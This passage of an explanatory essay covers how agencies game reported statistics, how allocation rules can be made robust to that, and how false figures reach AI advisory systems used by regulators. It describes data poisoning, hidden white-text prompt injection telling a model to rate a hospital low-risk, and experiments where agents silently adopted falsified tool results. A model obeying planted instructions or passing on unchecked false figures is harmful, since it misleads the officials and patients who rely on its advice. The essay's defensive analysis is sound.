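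The analyst can collect new data and refit the weight. The best fit is now 1/(1 + *b*²), where *b* is the weight in force when the agencies reported. If that weight was 1, the best fit is 0.5. Agencies exaggerate less when the weight is 0.5, so the next fit is 0.8, and the two after that are 0.61 and 0.73. The weight settles at about 0.68, where the best fit equals the weight already in force.

The ministry does slightly better if it sets the weight at 0.59 and keeps it there, but that may be difficult. In the data produced under a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 fits better. If the ministry switches to 0.74, its error falls to 0.26 until the agencies notice, and then rises to 0.37. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underuses information puts itself at a disadvantage. A ministry has no competitors, but its analysts will find the better-fitting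 weight every year, and somebody will have to reject it each time.

### Who loses when others exaggerate

Exaggeration does harm in this model because some agencies find it easier than others, so the ministry can't tell whether a high report reflects need or skill at misreporting. If every agency found it equally easy, they would all add the same amount, the ministry would subtract it, and a weight of 1 would give exact payments.

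Suppose half the agencies have a *g* of 2 and the other half, which never exaggerate, have a *g* of 0. At a weight of 1, each agency in the first group adds 2 units, and the ministry subtracts the average exaggeration, 1 unit, from every agency's figure. Each honest agency then receives 1 unit less than it needs, and each of the others receives 1 unit too much.

At a weight of 0.59, an honest agency with average need is only 0.35 units short. But if its need is 2 units above average, it loses another 0.82 units because the ministry gives its report less weight, leaving it 1.17 units short. The rule that is most accurate overall therefore treats some of the neediest honest agencies worse than the naive rule did.

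The model treats need and ease of misreporting as unrelated, but they may be related in practice, for example if the poorest town halls have the fewest staff to falsify records. Frankel and Kartik show that when exaggeration is limited and the neediest do least of it, the best weight can exceed 1. The model also counts only the accuracy of payments. If the ministry cared about the effort that agencies waste on misreporting, it would choose an even lower weight. A higher weight might be justified if it also encouraged useful work, such as treating more patients.

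### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Computer scientists study such decisions under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" designs a rule for sorting cases and a "Contestant" can alter his data, at a cost, before the Jury applies the rule. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly based on his original data. For certain kinds of manipulation cost, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods of learning a rule that is nearly as accurate as possible.

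An accurate rule can still be hard on honest people. Suppose agencies with a true score of at least 50 deserve a grant, and every agency can add up to 5 points by exaggerating. If the Jury moves the cut-off to 55, every deserving agency can reach it and no other can. But an agency with a true score of 52 now has to exaggerate to get the grant it deserves. If half the agencies can't exaggerate, no cut-off works. At 55 the Jury rejects deserving agencies that can't add points, and at 50 it accepts undeserving ones that can. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, by Milli and colleagues, and *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) study how such burdens fall on different groups.

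*Performative prediction*, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the broader case in which using a prediction changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a fastest-route forecast that becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road fills up. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that its own use produces, as the weight of 0.68 does. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error once people have responded to it, as the weight of 0.59 does.

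A rule can therefore fit its own data well without being a good rule. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows an extreme case, in which predictions pass demanding tests of calibration and still have the largest possible error. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen. Suppose a ministry publishes each school's chance of closing, and parents react so strongly that the forecasts come true. If it gives every school a 50 per cent chance, half of them close, so the forecasts are calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss. If it had given every school a zero chance, none would have closed and every forecast would have been right.

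Finding the best rule can also take too much computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a standard assumption of computer science is false, no efficient method for strategic classification can always find even a rule that no small change would improve. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it matters less for a public formula with five or ten weights than for a large model.

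*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticises researchers for treating people's reactions as a technical problem with an equilibrium to find, and calls for "continuous institutional engagement" instead. The criticism is partly right, because the best weight for a reported statistic depends on how easily each agency can misreport it, and that changes whenever a town hall gets new software or a neighbouring one is caught misreporting. But a ministry that stays engaged must still set a weight for next year's formula.

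The other objection is that strategic classification leaves out audit risk, which the full title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names as the missing lever. In the misreporting model, if audits made misreporting half as easy for every agency, the best weight would rise to 0.77 and the error would fall from 0.29 to 0.14. Choosing a better weight only lowered the error from 0.32 to 0.29.

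### The Kenya experiment

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a rule designed to anticipate manipulation on people who could earn money by manipulating it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Kenyan lenders use similar data to decide who can have a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app estimated characteristics such as income and intelligence and paid people according to the estimates.

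For the first few weeks, participants' pay did not depend on how they used their phones. The researchers then paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour at a time, such as by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, and estimated from the response how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple counts were easier than complicated measures such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day. People also differed in gaming ability, which is the difference that causes trouble in Frankel and Kartik's model. A person at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as one at the 10th.

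In the last stage, the researchers compared two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. One was a standard statistical rule fitted to the weeks without incentives. The other accounted for the estimated costs of manipulation. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. Some saw only that offer, while others also saw the rule's weights and had a calculator for their earnings.

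High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Dividing that by the estimated cost of manipulating texts, 0.035, implies that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look richer. The second rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which implies about 3 fewer. It left the weight on outgoing calls almost unchanged because calls cost much more to manipulate.

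| Typical error of a payment, all characteristics | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule designed for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The disclosed rule that allowed for manipulation had an error only 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret standard rule. When both rules were secret, the difference between them could have been due to chance. The difference between the disclosed rules for income alone could also have been due to chance, so the evidence for the new method comes from pooling all the characteristics.

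The experiment shows that a rule can account for manipulation, but it does not show that either rule predicted accurately. Under disclosure, the average payment was $3.96 with the standard rule and $3.54 with the other, and the typical error was larger than the payment. The researchers' model also overestimated the standard rule's error under disclosure, predicting $7.78.

The result's implications for reporting agencies are less clear. The participants changed how they actually used their phones, usually for a week at a time, whereas a hospital or town hall can enter a false number and has years to learn what works. A ministry also can't reasonably pay hospitals to manipulate their figures to measure how easy it is. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how hard each behavior would be to manipulate, but the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30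 with the measured difficulty. Past audits might give a ministry better estimates, at least for the kinds of manipulation that auditors can detect.

They also used simulations to examine the usual alternative, refitting the rule whenever behaviour changes. In one simulation, chosen to show how badly manipulation can damage a rule, the weights swung back and forth without settling. Each new rule looked accurate on the previous round's data and failed when people responded to it. Comparing the standard rule with one designed for manipulation on honest data alone would have led an official to choose the wrong one. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 in use, while the rule designed for manipulation had errors of 7.27 and 6.86.

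### Slopes and lotteries instead of thresholds

Spain's municipal grant jumped when a town passed 5,000 residents. Suppose the rate per resident had instead risen gradually from 96 euros at 4,000 residents to 113 at 6,000. A town of 4,900 that invented 101 people would have gained about 15,000 euros, compared with about 95,000 under the actual rule.

However, a slope gives more towns a reason to cheat a little. An invented resident would have brought a town of 4,300 about 135 euros under the sloping rule, instead of 96. A slope would also remove the bunching that reveals manipulation, so it makes most sense where an independent benchmark exists.

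A theoretical argument supports straight-line rules when a government does not know all the ways a figure can be manipulated. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any stepped or curved rule, there is a straight-line rule with at least as good a worst-case guarantee. But the rule with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the most accurate in ordinary years.

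Some benefits, such as a liver transplant, can't be given in partial amounts. For these, a lottery whose odds change gradually with the score can limit the gain from a false entry. In the Colombian example, one false entry lowered a family's score from 48.15 to 46.80 and moved it from no insurance to full insurance. If the chance of insurance had fallen evenly from 100 per cent at a score of 42 to zero at 52, the same entry would have raised the family's chance by 13.5 percentage points.

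Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg, who argue that random allocation can improve accuracy and reduce the effort people spend on manipulation. But two equally poor families could then get different results, which is hard to defend when the benefit is health insurance. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an early version of the Kenya study, add that randomising a rule makes it harder for people to know how they are being evaluated. Publishing the odds would partly address that concern. A lottery would also discourage manipulation by families more than by town halls, because a mayor who had 1,000 such records altered could still count on about 135 more insured families.

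### Using several indicators

A second indicator can help a great deal if it is hard to distort both. Suppose the ministry in the misreporting model has two reports of the same need, and distorting each one takes separate effort. The lowest possible error falls from 0.29 to 0.09 if agencies' skill at distorting one report is unrelated to their skill at distorting the other, but only to 0.14 if each agency is equally good at both. If a clerk can change two entries as easily as one, the second indicator may add nothing. Colombia's poverty questionnaire had many indicators, but the same town hall entered all of them.

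In Medicare Advantage, an American health insurance program, the government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, which the insurers report. Some insurers pay contractors to search medical charts for diagnoses they can add. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, would cost the government an extra $40 billion in 2025.

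The government agency in charge of the formula has removed some diagnoses from it, including angina and a form of malnutrition, because insurers could report them too freely. It has also given diabetes with and without complications the same weight, so insurers no longer gain by moving a patient from one category to the other. Suppose the extra cost of care is $1,000 without complications and $3,000 with them, and the formula pays $2,000 for both. If 80 per cent of an insurer's diabetic patients really do have complications, the insurer needs an average of $2,600 per patient and is $600 short.

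Kaur and colleagues show mathematically that an agency generally shouldn't exclude an indicator only because it is easy to manipulate. Such an indicator may be worth keeping if it predicts costs well and the remaining indicators are about as easy to manipulate. Dropping it is better when a more reliable indicator carries much of the same information. Which indicators to keep also depends on how much the formula reduces their weights, so an agency should decide both together. The case study simulated manipulation based on real reporting patterns, so it doesn't show how insurers would react to the new formula.

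More indicators can also make cheating easier to hide. The 2020 version of the Kenya study cites research by Niehaus and colleagues, who found that where officials are corruptible, adding poverty indicators can worsen the targeting of benefits because eligibility becomes harder to verify. An inspector can check in a minute whether a house has a cement floor, but would need longer to check whether 30 answers add up to the right score.

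### Keeping the formula secret

Colombia kept its later poverty formulas secret after municipal officials learned the first one and scores bunched at the cut-off. In 2016 the national planning agency replaced the calculation with a confidential one that predicts how much a household could earn, according to *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm*, an account of a 2021 discussion held by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. Nineteen social programmes used the resulting score, each with its own cut-off. The government argued that people would cheat if they knew how the system worked, and that disclosure would lead to a macroeconomic crisis.

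Good evidence, much of it from Colombia, supports the first half of that argument, but the second half is hard to believe. The loss that Camacho and Conover estimated for the first score was serious but far from a national crisis. The government had also begun to check interview answers against 34 public and private databases, and those checks would still catch many false answers even if the formula were public.

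The main objection, which CHRGJ reports from Joan López, a researcher at the Colombian organisation Fundación Karisma, is that people can't effectively challenge a score when they don't know how the government calculated it. During the pandemic, Colombia automatically selected and paid 2.9 million people who were not covered by other programmes. The payments arrived within weeks, which was an achievement, but nobody had to apply, so a family wrongly left out might not have had a refusal to appeal against. A secret formula can also hide the government's own mistakes, such as the wrong minimum wage that many town halls apparently entered under the first system.

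Keeping the decision rule secret is also unreliable. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in a day. A reporting agency handles far more cases than the fraudster did. If a score is a weighted sum of 20 answers plus a constant, anyone with the answers and exact scores of 21 sufficiently different families can calculate every weight.

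Leaking the rule to only some agencies may be worse than publishing it. In the misreporting model, if all agencies can misreport equally easily and know the rule, the ministry can subtract the distortion and pay each of them correctly. If only half know it, they gain at the expense of the other half. Large agencies with many records and good analysts would probably be the first to work it out. Secrecy also doesn't stop agencies from guessing which direction helps them. English schools submitted generous grades in 2020 without knowing the details of the model that would adjust them.

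In the Kenya experiment, moving from a secret standard rule to a disclosed rule designed to anticipate manipulation increased the error by 9.3 per cent, which gives some idea of how much accuracy secrecy preserves. That figure can't be applied to Colombia, where the stakes are much higher, but a government should have a similar estimate before it refuses to explain a decision. Until it has one, it could show each family the answers on file and let an independent body inspect the formula and rerun disputed scores. A family could then correct a false income or a missing child without learning the weights, although it would have to trust that body's judgement of whether the weights were fair.

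## Protecting the inputs of AI advisory systems

A government can publish a formula, keep it secret or let an independent body inspect it. It has fewer options with an AI advisory system built on a large language model, because the system has no short list of weights to publish or leak. The system processes figures and text together, and a change in either can change its advice. This prevents a hospital that supplies the data from calculating exactly what number to report to get the advice it wants, but also leaves the official who receives the advice unable to tell how much any number counted.

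### Choosing whom to inspect

In mid-2025 the British government announced an AI warning system for the NHS in England. According to its press release, the finished system could search hospital databases for patterns of abuse, serious injury and death. If it flagged concerns, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, would send specialist inspectors. The first part, due in November 2025, was meant to flag hospitals with more stillbirths, newborn deaths and brain injuries than expected. The system also reads reports from staff working outside hospitals, according to Health Tech World's *NHS trials AI tool to detect patient safety risks*. Pulse's *New AI warning system to prompt 'rapid response' CQC inspections* quotes the government's plan, under which a flag "could trigger" an inspection, which suggests that a person still decides.

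Hospitals enter much of this information themselves. A stillbirth is hard to hide, but hospitals may be able to influence the expected number used for comparison. Suppose the system adjusts for mothers' health, and a hospital has 12 stillbirths when 8 were expected, an excess of 50 per cent. If the hospital starts to record more mothers as high-risk and the expected number rises to 11, the excess falls to 9 per cent. Staff reports create a different problem, because a ward where nurses report every mistake can look more dangerous than one where they have learned to keep quiet.

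The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, launched a language-model assistant called Elsa in June 2025. The FDA said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets, but Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) described this as a future use and noted that the agency had not said what kind of inspection it meant. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, quoted the FDA's commissioner as saying that AI was helping inspectors find "high-yield" targets.

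By May 2026 the FDA had connected a new version of Elsa to its own data, but its announcement did not explain how Elsa would help manage inspections, according to Medmarc's *FDA Unveils Upgrades for the Agency's Elsa AI Agent*. The agency was also testing one-day inspections and had carried out 46 by the end of April. *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*, a note by the law firm Sidley, reports that a risk analysis helps decide which sites qualify and that staff remain involved. It is unclear whether Elsa contributes to that analysis.

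Both systems influence where inspectors go, and neither is known to recommend funding. This makes false figures more dangerous in one respect, because a reassuring figure can keep inspectors, the people most likely to discover that it was false, away from the hospital or factory that reported it.

### Four routes for a false figure

A manipulated figure can enter through the *training data*. If a model learns from years in which badly run hospitals reported short waiting lists, it may learn to give short lists too much weight. Correcting the old records does not change what the model has learned, so its developer has to retrain it. The FDA says that Elsa's models do not train on data from the companies it regulates. This keeps those companies' false figures out of the training data, but Elsa could still read them when it answers a question.

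The second route is a *database* that the system searches when an official asks a question. Many government systems work in a similar way, though most of those that researchers have counted serve the public. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites a count of 89 such services, across 28 US federal agencies, that look up passages in official documents before answering. False entries and corrections both take effect from the next answer.

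The system can also distort accurate records by itself. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without errors but leave out a required filter, or select patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. Such queries have the same effect as selective counting, though nobody intended it, and the official sees an answer that looks normal.

Documents that agencies submit are a third route for manipulation. A hospital's improvement plan contains figures and arguments for believing them. It could also contain text that people don't notice but the model reads, such as an instruction in white letters on a white background to rate the hospital as low-risk. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

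Finally, the *official's question* can contain the false figure. An official who has read a hospital's press release might ask, "Given that this hospital has cut its list by 8 per cent, where should inspectors go instead?" Even if the database contains evidence against the 8 per cent figure, the system may accept it because the official has stated it as fact.

### What changes without a fixed formula

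Colombian town halls could aim for a poverty score of 47. A hospital facing an AI advisory system has no such number to aim for, so its manipulation is less likely to produce the bunching that exposed the town halls. But if the regulator uses a commercially available model, the hospital can give ten drafts of its report to the same model and submit the one that gets the best assessment, and the regulator would never see the other nine. These tests would be only a rough guide, because the regulator's instructions and other data would differ.

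A ministry can reduce the weight of an easily manipulated figure in a formula. With a language model, it can usually only instruct the model to give the figure less weight, and the effect of doing so is uncertain.

Officials may also defer to the advice, because well-written reasons can give the impression that somebody has already checked the evidence. It is unknown how often this happens with reported statistics, because the experiments described below tested models, not officials using them.

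A language model can detect irregularities that a formula can't. A model that read Colombia's 45,000 matching interviews from a single day, and was instructed to look for irregularities, might well have flagged them.

### Experiments with false and contradictory data

No published experiment appears to have tested a case in which an agency with a stake in the result reports a false official statistic and a language model advises an official on it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on false evidence in general.

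Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a number. The topics were customer retention, advertising returns and the prevalence of a disease. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three and sometimes supported its estimate with statistics that its study could not have produced. For example, it reported a retention rate from 2,400 customers with a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate of 75 per cent, the width should be about

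2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.035

which is 3.5 percentage points, nearly 60 times as wide.

The researchers measured how far the dissenting source pulled the model away from the others:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenting estimate − average of the others)

Pull measures how far the model's estimate moved from the majority figure (0) towards the dissenting figure (1). In one case the majority figure was about 82 per cent and the dissenting figure was 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the narrow interval as suspicious, but its final estimate was 52 to 55 per cent, a pull of 0.82 to 0.91.

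It is reasonable to trust a source more because it describes a sensible method. But adding impossible statistics to that description increased the source's influence on the models further, by about 74 per cent of the increase from adding valid statistics. The models would have been less misled if the source had given no statistics.

The table shows the results for the public health topic, where the flaw was an implausibly high correlation.

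| Model | Identified the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Questioned the statistic when weighing four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 93% | 3.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 75% | 1.1% |

(GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in 20 per cent of reviews. Its reasoning was not available for the second test.)

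The two columns differ in more than attention, because the models were told to review the statistics in the first case and to produce an estimate in the second. Pradhan and Goley therefore told the models to verify the statistics while weighing the sources. They conclude that this produced general distrust instead of better judgement. That is slightly too negative about Claude Opus 4.5, for which the pull of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43 and that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. But for Sonnet 4.5, the pull of valid statistics fell slightly more than that of impossible ones.

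A warning from the model can be uninformative too. When reviewing single claims, all six models criticised every claim, including the sound ones. An official who received a warning about every figure would soon stop reading the warnings.

Tao and Yin (2026) study the database route in *When Tools Silently Lie*. They gave AI agents small data-analysis tasks and secretly altered the result of a calculation or search, while leaving the underlying table correct. Across 118 tasks, the success rate of GPT-based agents fell from 92–99 per cent to 59–67 per cent, depending on the software that ran them. The next table shows three models running in the same software on 34 numerical tasks.

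| Model | Correct with true results | Correct with altered results | Adopted the false answer without checking or comment, when exposed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 32% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% | 38% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68% | 26% |

In a separate test, agents that had received false evidence answered a second time. If the data were now correct, they gave the right answer in 47 of 48 cases when they reviewed their earlier work and in all 48 when they started again. They never gave the right answer if the data were still false. A falsified statistic will usually still be false on the second attempt, because a hospital that has falsified its own records will supply the same total each time the system requests it.

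Models handle a false figure better when it conflicts with something else they can see, but still not reliably. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put errors into otherwise clean tables and told models to watch for them. When able to run code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables, but 83 per cent when a table contained extreme values, 55 per cent when it contained obviously invalid entries, and 41 per cent when entries contradicted each other, such as a journey that ended before it began. In some of the failures, the model may have noticed the error but corrected it wrongly.

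Out-of-date figures can also mislead AI systems. In *AgentCheck* (2026), all five agents did worst on tests with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. The best agent overall passed 29 of 40 such tests, and the weakest passed 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five used a 2011 census figure, even though the data included the year.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, studied false premises in questions by giving four small open models problems that each lacked a necessary fact, such as a price. If the question added that a man called Jones was born in Ohio, the models usually replied that they could not work out the total. If the added claim was instead that he sold each item for $3, they warned about missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often. The largest model's warning rate fell from 91 to 79 per cent when the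 question concerned a person in the problem.

Madiraju points out that accepting what the questioner says is normal in conversation, so this was not necessarily a mistake. An official may want to know what would follow if the 8 per cent were true. The system's answer should at least show which figures came from the question and which from the records.

The choice of model also matters. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one model designed to run on people's own devices gave confident answers to 69 per cent of 110 questions with false premises. Comparable models did so at least 42 percentage points less often.

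None of these experiments used the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which may make fewer of these mistakes. But even a model that made no mistakes could not detect a false figure that was plausible and consistent with all the other data it had.

### What the rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a "high-risk" system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires the system to cope with errors and inconsistencies and to resist attacks, including inputs designed to mislead it and tampering with its training data. Article 26 applies more directly to figures that arrive after the system is in use. It requires the organisation using the system to ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only so far as it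 controls them, and a regulator that receives totals from hospitals has little control over those data.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties on data governance and human oversight stayed the same. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

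Even after 2027, some advisory systems will probably not be covered by the strict rules. The list of high-risk uses includes determining who qualifies for public benefits, marking exams and certain kinds of police work, but not choosing which hospitals to inspect or deciding how much money a region should get.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published non-binding joint guidance on AI data security. They advise organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, control access, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes. They also discuss deliberately corrupted data. But a hospital is an authorised source of its own waiting-list figures, so a false total from it could pass most of these checks.

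An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to test and monitor it, keep people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal. Whether selecting inspection targets counts as high-impact depends on how heavily the decision relies on the AI.

More recently, *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for German public bodies, has included a check for statements that the supplied material does not support or that contradict known facts. A model that repeats a hospital's false total could pass this check, unless the true total was already known. *MÖVE* also recommends linking each claim to its source passage. An official could then find the hospital's report quickly, but the link would not show whether the report was true.

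The UK Statistics Authority's 2015 standard is more useful for this problem than the newer AI rules because it tells statisticians to consider the motives of the people who enter the data. It covers official statistics but not the AI systems that use them.

### Signatures, provenance records and logs

A *hash* is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A hospital makes a *digital signature* by combining the hash with a secret key, and the regulator checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, somebody with the hospital's secret key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since.

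A *provenance record* sets out a figure's history, including who entered it, which records it came from and which program added them up. A *tamper-evident log* protects that history by linking each entry to the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the method for calculating a hash, and *h*ₙ is the hash stored with entry *n*. If somebody alters entry 40, the hash of that entry and of every later one will no longer match. That person could then recalculate all those hashes, so the regulator should keep its own copy of the latest one.

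If a clerk deletes 4,000 real patients before the hospital signs its total, the signature will still be valid even though the total is false. Patil gives a short proof for government document databases that checking signatures alone offers no protection against an insider with a valid key. Signed records are still worth keeping because they stop an agency from denying that it sent a figure or quietly changing it later. They can also reveal that somebody removed thousands of entries just before a deadline, but only if someone reads them. Washington's police system logged every change of offence, but no unit routinely checked the log.

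Patil also tested ways to catch false numbers that have valid signatures. Some defences compare the general meaning of passages, which hardly changes when a number does. A passage with a tax deduction raised from $15,000 to $65,000 scored 0.9998 for similarity to the original, where 1 means no difference. These defences missed 79 to 90 per cent of 430 altered passages from US tax documents. A program that extracted each amount and compared it with other documents caught all 430.

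That result is impressive, but the tax authority states the same deduction in many documents, whereas a waiting-list total may come from the hospital alone. When the program finds no second source, it can only mark the number "unverified".

### Which safeguard catches what

*Anomaly detection* means searching for figures that are improbable or impossible. For example, if 20 patients each give a hospital a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 can't be right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study that applied a related check to about 250,000 results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Many of these inconsistencies were presumably honest mistakes. Such checks are powerful when their assumptions hold, as *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes, but they show only whether numbers are consistent with each other. Running them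 in ordinary code is safer than relying on a language model to apply them unprompted.

An advisory system can limit the harm from manipulated statistics by stating its uncertainty, although this cannot detect the manipulation. The system should flag any figures that nobody has confirmed and show whether its advice would change if they were wrong.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases and experiments above, since nobody has tested all these safeguards side by side.

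| Safeguard | Falsification | Reclassification | Selective counting | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, provenance records and logs | Weak, except for changes after signing | Fair if a record's category changed later | Fair for deletions and late entries | None |
| Anomaly detection | Fair for crude or sudden cases | Fair if one category falls as another rises | Fair if totals stop adding up | Weak |
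| Independent benchmark | Strong | Strong if it applies its own categories | Strong if it covers the people left out | Strong only if it measures the real purpose, such as patients' health |
| Stated uncertainty | Limits harm from unconfirmed figures | Limits harm if the categories are disputed | Limits harm if the coverage is unclear | Little use, since the figure is accurate |
| Human review of the advice alone | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
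| Human review of sampled records | Strong with outside evidence, such as calls to patients | Strong if the original account survives | Strong if the sample includes removed cases | Fair if a specialist judges the decisions |
| Route for appeal | Fair if the people harmed find out | Fair if they can see the category | Fair if they learn that they were left out | Weak |

The difference between reviewing a recommendation and reviewing the records behind it matters most for AI advisory systems. An official who reads only the recommendation has no more evidence than the system had. Reviewers need the underlying records and, as the Gujarat experiment suggests, should not depend on the agency they are checking.

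An agency that benefits from a false figure won't appeal against it. Appeals have to come from those the figure harms, such as a patient who has dropped off a list or a hospital that an AI system has wrongly singled out. They can appeal only if somebody tells them which figures the advice was based on.

### A waiting list that falls by 8 per cent

In an invented case, a hospital starts March with 50,000 entries on its waiting list. In a normal month it adds 13,400, completes 11,500 and removes another 1,900 for other reasons, so the list stays the same. This March it again adds 13,400 and completes 11,500, and the number of treatments does not rise, but it reports a closing list of 46,000. The unexplained removals come to

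50,000 + 13,400 − 11,500 − 46,000 = 5,900

which is 4,000 more than usual.

The hospital also submits a report in which it praises its "clinically led validation". According to the report, staff checked 400 removals and found 99 per cent correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.9 to 99.1. The regulator's AI system recommends taking the hospital off the inspection list because of its shorter waiting list and careful checks.

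The signature on the data is valid. According to the log, one login removed 3,800 entries in the last two days of March, which could be a legitimate clean-up or a rush to meet a target. The hospital changed its computer system in February, according to the provenance record, so a large number of duplicates is plausible.

Anomaly detection flags the fall because the list has not moved by more than 1.5 per cent in any month for two years. A second check flags the hospital's report because the margin for a sample of 400 should be about 1 percentage point, not 0.1. Neither flag proves manipulation, but the monthly totals make some explanations less likely. If the hospital had turned away referrals, it would have added fewer entries. If it had moved thousands of patients to active monitoring and recorded this on time, its completed pathways would have risen.

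The official asks the system to repeat its analysis with a list of 50,000, as if none of the 4,000 extra removals were justified. The hospital goes back onto the inspection list. This shows that the original advice depended on removals that nobody outside the hospital had checked, so the official postpones the decision.

Outside reviewers draw 200 of the 5,900 removals at random, read the notes and telephone the patients. They find that 24 (12 per cent) still need treatment, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. This suggests the hospital wrongly removed about 700 patients, and probably between 440 and 970. Most of the fall was a correction, but the hospital's claim of 99 per cent accuracy was far too high.

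Nineteen of the 24 had failed to answer a single text message, so removing them was selective counting. The other five are listed in the notes as having declined treatment, but they say nobody asked them. Those entries may be false, and investigators would have to examine who made them and why.

The official sends inspectors because of the wrongful removals, even though the list really is shorter. The hospital restores the 24 patients with their original waiting times and can challenge the reviewers' findings. It also has to write to the other 5,700 people it removed to tell them how to get back on the list, because the sample shows that hundreds of them probably still need treatment but doesn't identify them.
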